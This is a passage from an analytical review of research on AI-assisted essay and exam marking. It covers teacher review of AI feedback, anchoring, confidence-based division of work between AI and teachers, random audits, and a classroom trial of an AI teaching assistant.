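One student called almond milk and oat milk "substitutes", but the criterion asked for "substitutes in consumption". The AI drafted a general question about how the two products were related. An assistant kept it and added, "What kind of substitutes are they?" Many of the edits made the AI's question more specific in this way, because the AI had instructions not to give away answers and its questions could be too vague for a student who was nearly right. The AI did much of the searching and phrasing, while the assistants decided how big a hint each student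 needed.

### What the students gained

Students whose assistants used FeedbackWriter raised their average score from 47% on the first draft to 69% on the revision. The other students' average rose from 50% to 67%. After adjusting for first-draft scores and for differences between students and assistants, the researchers estimated the advantage at 5 percentage points, or nearly two more criteria per essay.

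The paper also describes the 5-point gain as 0.50 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 70th. This may overstate the gain, because scores on the revisions had a standard deviation of 17 points. By that measure, the gain is about 0.3 standard deviations, which would move the same student only to about the 61st percentile. The larger figure presumably uses the smaller spread that remains after the adjustments.

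The two groups did about equally well on a test of the same economics shortly afterwards (59% and 56%, p = 0.31). The assistants didn't save any time either, but they wrote more comments with AI, averaging 15 on the first draft of the second essay, compared with 7.5 without it. Some of the gain in the revisions may have come simply from students having more comments to act on.

The scoring of the revisions is also a problem, because GPT-4o did it with the same procedure FeedbackWriter uses to judge each criterion. Suppose the AI wrongly decides that a first draft doesn't meet a criterion because the student put the idea in unusual words. The assistant passes on the comment, the student rewrites the sentence, and the AI now counts the criterion as met. The score goes up even though the first draft already met the criterion. Students in the other group would rarely have received that comment,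 so this kind of error favours FeedbackWriter. The researchers chose AI scoring partly because scores varied so much between assistants, and they recommend that future studies use reliable human scores.

### Whether the accepted judgements were right

The assistants kept 88.7% of the AI's judgements. Lu and colleagues cite this as evidence that the AI's scores are valid, but the assistants could see each judgement when they made their own. The figure also seems to include any judgements the assistants left unchanged without checking. Nobody tested whether the accepted judgements were right.

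The closest thing to such a test is a separate check of the AI scorer, in which an expert spent more than 13 hours judging 60 essays on all 35 criteria. The AI agreed with 84.6% of the expert's judgements. If the expert was right and the essays were typical, the AI was wrong 15.4% of the time, but the assistants changed only 11.3% of its judgements. Even if every change corrected an error, about 4% of judgements would still be wrong, or more than one per essay. If only half of the changes corrected errors, the assistants introduced as many errors as they removed.

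The number of changes is uncertain. The researchers also report an average of 2.83 changes per essay, which would make about 2,000 instead of 2,747. By the lower count, at least 7% of the judgements would still be wrong.

On the first essay assignment, the assistants who had FeedbackWriter changed between four and five of the AI's judgements per essay. The other assistants, who had it for the second assignment, changed fewer than one. The researchers attribute the difference to clearer criteria for the second assignment, and they may be right. But they report the AI's accuracy only for both assignments combined, so less careful checking by the second group may also have contributed.

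In interviews, the assistants said they made up their own minds before looking at the AI's judgement. They found the AI too strict more often than too lenient, and preferred this to the reverse. One said of lenient errors, "If it said it was good when it wasn't, I might skip over something." The researchers therefore suggest that such systems should err on the strict side. That is reasonable for comments on a draft, where an unfair criticism makes the student do unnecessary rewriting. It is riskier for final marks, because the Greek teachers often left harsh marks too low, especially when they believed an AI had given them.

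### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

The assistants chose to judge first, but a system can enforce this, and so prevent anchoring, by hiding the AI's answer until the teacher has entered one. *Shaping Human-AI Collaboration in Education* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, AAAI 2026) compared judging before and after seeing the AI's answer in an experiment with 59 pre-service teachers.

Each participant predicted the final grades of 25 students from eight facts about each student, including earlier grades, absences, study time and the parents' education. One group saw the AI's prediction before making their own. The other group predicted first, then saw the AI's prediction and could revise. Neither group learned the actual grades during the experiment.

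| | AI first | Teacher first |
|---|---|---|
| Average error when teacher and AI agreed | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Average error when they disagreed | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Confidence when they agreed (1 to 7) | 5.93 | 5.68 |
| Confidence when they disagreed (1 to 7) | 5.94 | 5.26 |

Overall, the order made no clear difference to the size of the errors. When teachers disagreed with the AI, those who had predicted first were closer to the actual grade, but this difference could be due to chance. The two groups may also have disagreed with the AI about different students, since people who see the AI's prediction first might depart from it only when they feel strongly. The researchers excluded outliers before the analysis, which left no error larger than 4, so the results can't show whether either order prevents occasional very bad predictions.

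Teachers who went first were less confident in their final predictions. Wang and colleagues see this as a drawback and recommend designing systems to protect users' confidence, but they also found that more confident participants tended to make larger errors, after controlling for trust in the AI. Learning that an AI disagrees with you is a good reason to be less sure. A teacher who doubts the mark they gave an essay could reread the essay, whereas these participants could only look again at the same eight facts.

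The task was quite unlike marking, because nobody can verify a prediction about a future grade by reading a student's work. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether judging first makes teachers read more carefully.

An earlier paper, *To Trust or to Think* (2021) by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, argued that "cognitive forcing functions" can reduce overreliance on AI. These make people think before they accept an AI's advice, for example by asking for their own answer first. Wang and colleagues cite that paper as consistent with their finding that whether people answer before or after seeing the AI's advice has no significant direct effect on performance. The two claims are compatible, because people who think first may also follow less of the AI's good advice. Wang and colleagues also cite a 2022 study, again on predicting students' results, in which Rastogi and others attributed poor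 decisions mainly to anchoring when people saw the AI's answer first.

When teachers assess all the work themselves before seeing the AI's assessment, the AI serves as a second marker. This takes at least as long as marking without AI, so it makes more sense for an exam that would otherwise have two human markers than for weekly homework.

### Leaving the easy answers to the AI

To save time, a school could let the AI mark the answers for which it has high confidence and send only the others to the teacher. Suppose a test produces 150 answers. The AI has high confidence for 110 of them and marks 97% of those correctly. It has low confidence for the other 40 and marks 65% of those correctly, while the teacher would mark 85% correctly.

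| | Answers | Right if the AI marks everything | Right if the teacher marks the uncertain ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is confident | 110 | 106.7 | 106.7 |
| AI is uncertain | 40 | 26 | 34 |
| Total | 150 | 132.7 (88.5%) | 140.7 (93.8%) |

The teacher reads 40 answers instead of 150, and accuracy rises by more than five points. If the teacher would mark 95% of the other 110 correctly, a teacher marking the whole test alone would get 138.5 marks right, or 92.3%. The split would then do better than either the teacher or the AI alone. The teacher doesn't need to be good at spotting AI errors, because the teacher never reviews the AI's marks.

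For the same reason, nobody catches the AI's errors on the 110 answers it is confident about. At 97% accuracy, there are only about three. But suppose the AI is just as confident and marks only 85% of them correctly, perhaps because many students answer a question on the new test using a method missing from the mark scheme. The total marked correctly falls to 127.5, or 85%, well below what the teacher would have achieved alone. The teacher would notice nothing unusual, since the 40 answers in the teacher's pile look the same as before.

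### Whether an AI grader knows when it is unsure

Splitting the work this way depends on the AI being less confident when it is wrong, and the evidence is not encouraging. Levine and colleagues, who tested models on photographs of handwritten mathematics, considered using disagreement between models to flag marks for a second look. This would have required some models to be consistently stricter than others, and none were. Repeated marking gave no reliable warning of errors in the Brussels tests either.

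Some errors are especially hard to catch because the AI's account of the work looks complete. In the best of the three models that Levine and colleagues tested, 87% of errors came from misreading the student's handwriting. When photographs were blurred or rotated, the models occasionally invented working that was not on the page, sometimes resembling the instructor's solution. In one example, the AI transcribed a correct final answer that the student had not written. A school may do better to send every blurred or rotated photograph to a teacher than to ask the AI to rate its confidence.

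A cautious system can also leave most of the work to people. Levine and colleagues describe an earlier study of a handwritten calculus exam by Kortemeyer and others. Filtering by confidence brought the AI's marks closer to those of human graders, but people still had to review 70% of the items. In the class above, that would mean 105 answers instead of 40.

Teachers using TC-MAG's confidence labels could open any answer and change its mark. When the work is split between AI and teacher, a wrong label means the teacher never sees the answer.

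### What random checks add

The teacher can guard against this by also marking a random sample of the confident answers, preferably without seeing the AI's marks. For example, the teacher could check 20 of the 110 and mark the rest by hand if the AI got two or more of the 20 wrong.

| | AI is right on 97% of confident answers | AI is right on 85% of them |
|---|---|---|
| Expected errors in a sample of 20 | 0.6 | 3 |
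| Chance of finding at least one | 46% | 96% |
| Chance of finding two or more | 12% | 82% |

This rule would usually expose the bad test, but when the AI is doing well it would lead to some unnecessary marking about one time in eight. The teacher would read 60 answers instead of 40, still far fewer than 150. These figures assume that the teacher recognises every error in the sample, so the real chances would be somewhat lower.

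A teacher can estimate how often the AI is wrong by checking a random sample, but will find few of the individual errors. If there are three errors among the 110, a sample of 20 will include an average of about 0.5 of them. The sample can also miss a problem that affects only a few students. If four students used an unusual method and the AI marked all of them wrongly, there is a 44% chance that the sample would include none of them. A teacher who knows which students tend to work that way could add their answers to the sample.

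### Where to draw the line

In the invented class, the line between confident and uncertain was already set. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) worked out how to choose that line and tested the result. Two of the three economists also worked on the X-ray experiment described earlier. In the new experiment, adults recruited online judged whether statements taken from Wikipedia were true or false.

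GPT-4o estimated the probability that each statement was true. The researchers then adjusted the estimates using statements with known answers, so that about 80% of the statements rated at 80% really were true. Call this probability *x*. If the AI decides alone, it answers "true" when *x* is above one half and "false" when it is below, so its chance of being right is whichever is larger, *x* or 1 − *x*. Let V(*x*) be the chance that a person is right after seeing the AI's estimate. The rule is to give the statement to a person if

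V(*x*) > max(*x*, 1 − *x*)

The comparison uses the accuracy of a person who has seen the AI's estimate, because seeing it may change how people work.

To measure V, the researchers had 1,501 people judge 30 statements each with the AI's probability estimate on screen. When the estimate was 50%, people were right 62% of the time, clearly improving on the AI. When it was 81%, they were right about 79% of the time and would have done slightly better by following the AI. Under the best split, the AI judged statements when its estimate was below 33% or above 69%, and people judged the rest.

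The researchers then tested several arrangements on new participants.

| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide everything, without AI | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| AI decides everything | about 73.3% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest without its estimate | 74.7% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest and see its estimate | 74.9% |

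Dividing the statements between the AI and people worked better than giving people AI help with all of them, and it took less than half as much of their time. Once the AI had handled the statements it was confident about, showing people its estimates for the rest made no significant difference. If the same holds for marking, a teacher could mark the 40 uncertain answers without seeing the AI's scores, and so would not be anchored by them.

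People did worse than the AI on cases where its confidence was high, mainly because they trusted their own impressions too much. Of the statements that participants in the first stage called definitely false, 29% were true. They also spent about 40% less time on statements the AI rated as certainly true than on those it left undecided, although Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the reduced effort did only modest harm.

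The experiment also tested a simpler display for schools that want a person to make every decision. It showed one of three values instead of an exact estimate. Accuracy was 72.5%, practically the same as with the full range.

The gains were small, and they may differ for teachers, who know more about their subject than the participants knew about random statements. A school would also struggle to copy the method, because the researchers had almost 42,000 statements with known answers, while a teacher writing a new test has none. However, they point out that a sample of cases with known answers is enough to readjust an AI's estimates when conditions change. Random checks would gradually build such a sample if the school kept the results from one test to the next.

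When the work is split, the teacher marks the difficult answers and the AI marks the rest. The teacher then doesn't see how most of the class answered, which matters if the marks are supposed to guide the next lesson. No human reviews the answers the AI is confident about, so if those marks count towards an important grade, they could fall under the EU's restrictions on fully automated decisions.

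### Disagreement as a subject for moderation

When several people mark important work, they often meet to compare judgements and agree on a standard, which teachers call moderation. *AI-augmented judgement in teacher performance assessment* (Ersozlu, Ledger and colleagues, 2026) describes adding an AI to this process at the University of Newcastle in Australia. The work being marked was portfolios from final-year pre-service teachers, containing lesson plans, samples of their pupils' work and written reflections. Assessors there usually spend three to four hours on each portfolio.

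In the planned workflow, the assessor first reads the portfolio and forms a judgement. An AI system built on GPT-4 then shows excerpts relevant to each criterion, with draft feedback and a suggested score. The assessor checks these against the portfolio and accepts, changes or rejects them. If the assessor disagrees with the AI, they explain why, and the case is used in the moderation meeting. The assessor still decides whether the evidence is good enough for a particular level.

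In a workshop, six assessors each marked one portfolio without AI and then a different one with the system. The average time per portfolio fell from 78.8 minutes to about 13, and the share of feedback that cited evidence from the portfolio rose from 33% to 78%. Assessors also found the work much less demanding with the system.

The reported time saving is hard to trust. Every assessor worked first without the AI and then with it on a different portfolio, and the times with AI are approximate. One assessor took 175 minutes without AI, almost twice the length of the session, and excluding that assessor brings the average down to about 60 minutes. It is also unclear how assessors could read a portfolio, form an independent judgement and check the AI's evidence in 13 minutes. In the workshop, they may have started from the AI's draft, which would defeat the purpose of judging first.

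The AI's feedback closely agreed with the assessors' own in 52% of judgements. In another 26%, the AI and the assessors reached the same overall judgement but based it on different evidence. They reached different conclusions in 15%, and in the remaining 7% the AI pointed to evidence that the assessors hadn't mentioned. Disagreement was more common when the evidence was thin or implicit, and the assessors said disagreement made them go back to the portfolio and spell out their reasons.

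Ersozlu and colleagues say they compared accuracy but report no measure of it, so we don't know who was right in the 15% or how many of the agreed judgements were wrong. A meeting that discusses only disagreements will miss any error that the AI and the assessor share, and they may share more errors if the assessor has read the AI's draft first. Discussing a few randomly chosen cases of agreement as well would help, for the same reason that a teacher should check some of the AI's confident marks.

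The researchers also propose, but haven't tested, a display for disagreements. It would show the AI's suggested level, the excerpt behind the suggestion and the wording of the criterion, with a space for the assessor to add contrary evidence. Assessors would then have to look for such evidence in the portfolio instead of just stating a different opinion.

### A classroom trial of an AI teaching assistant

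One large trial tested how teachers' use of AI affected their students, but it was not about marking. In *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, Sungu, Lira and Duckworth randomly gave some teachers in a chain of Turkish private schools a ChatGPT-based assistant adapted to the national curriculum. The trial covered 193 teachers and more than 2,800 students over ten weeks in spring 2025, according to Barshay (2026), in *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price*.

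Students whose teachers had the assistant were slightly less motivated (by 0.11 standard deviations) and found their courses less interesting and enjoyable. Their exam results did not change on average, but both results and confidence fell among students of lower-performing teachers. The control group could use other AI tools, so the trial compared the assistant with whatever teachers chose to use, rather than with teaching without AI.

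Teachers used the assistant mainly to produce lecture notes, assignments and exams. Kirschner's *Efficient ≠ Good* reports that about two-thirds of their conversations were of this kind, and only a small share dealt with matters such as students' misconceptions. The trial therefore provides no direct evidence about AI marking or diagnosis. Students may find a lesson dull because a chatbot wrote the notes, but that doesn't show whether their teacher would catch a wrong score.

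It is more relevant to the assumption that teachers will improve what an AI drafts. The typical conversation contained only two teacher prompts, which the researchers interpret as accepting the output with little revision. Teachers may have edited the material afterwards, but the researchers did not examine what they used in class. In an interview reprinted in FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds*, Sungu suspects that stronger teachers treat the output as a first draft, while weaker ones use it as it is. The economics assistants who edited FeedbackWriter's comments had all earned top grades in the course and spent a semester training to give feedback, so less well-prepared markers might correct less of the AI's output.
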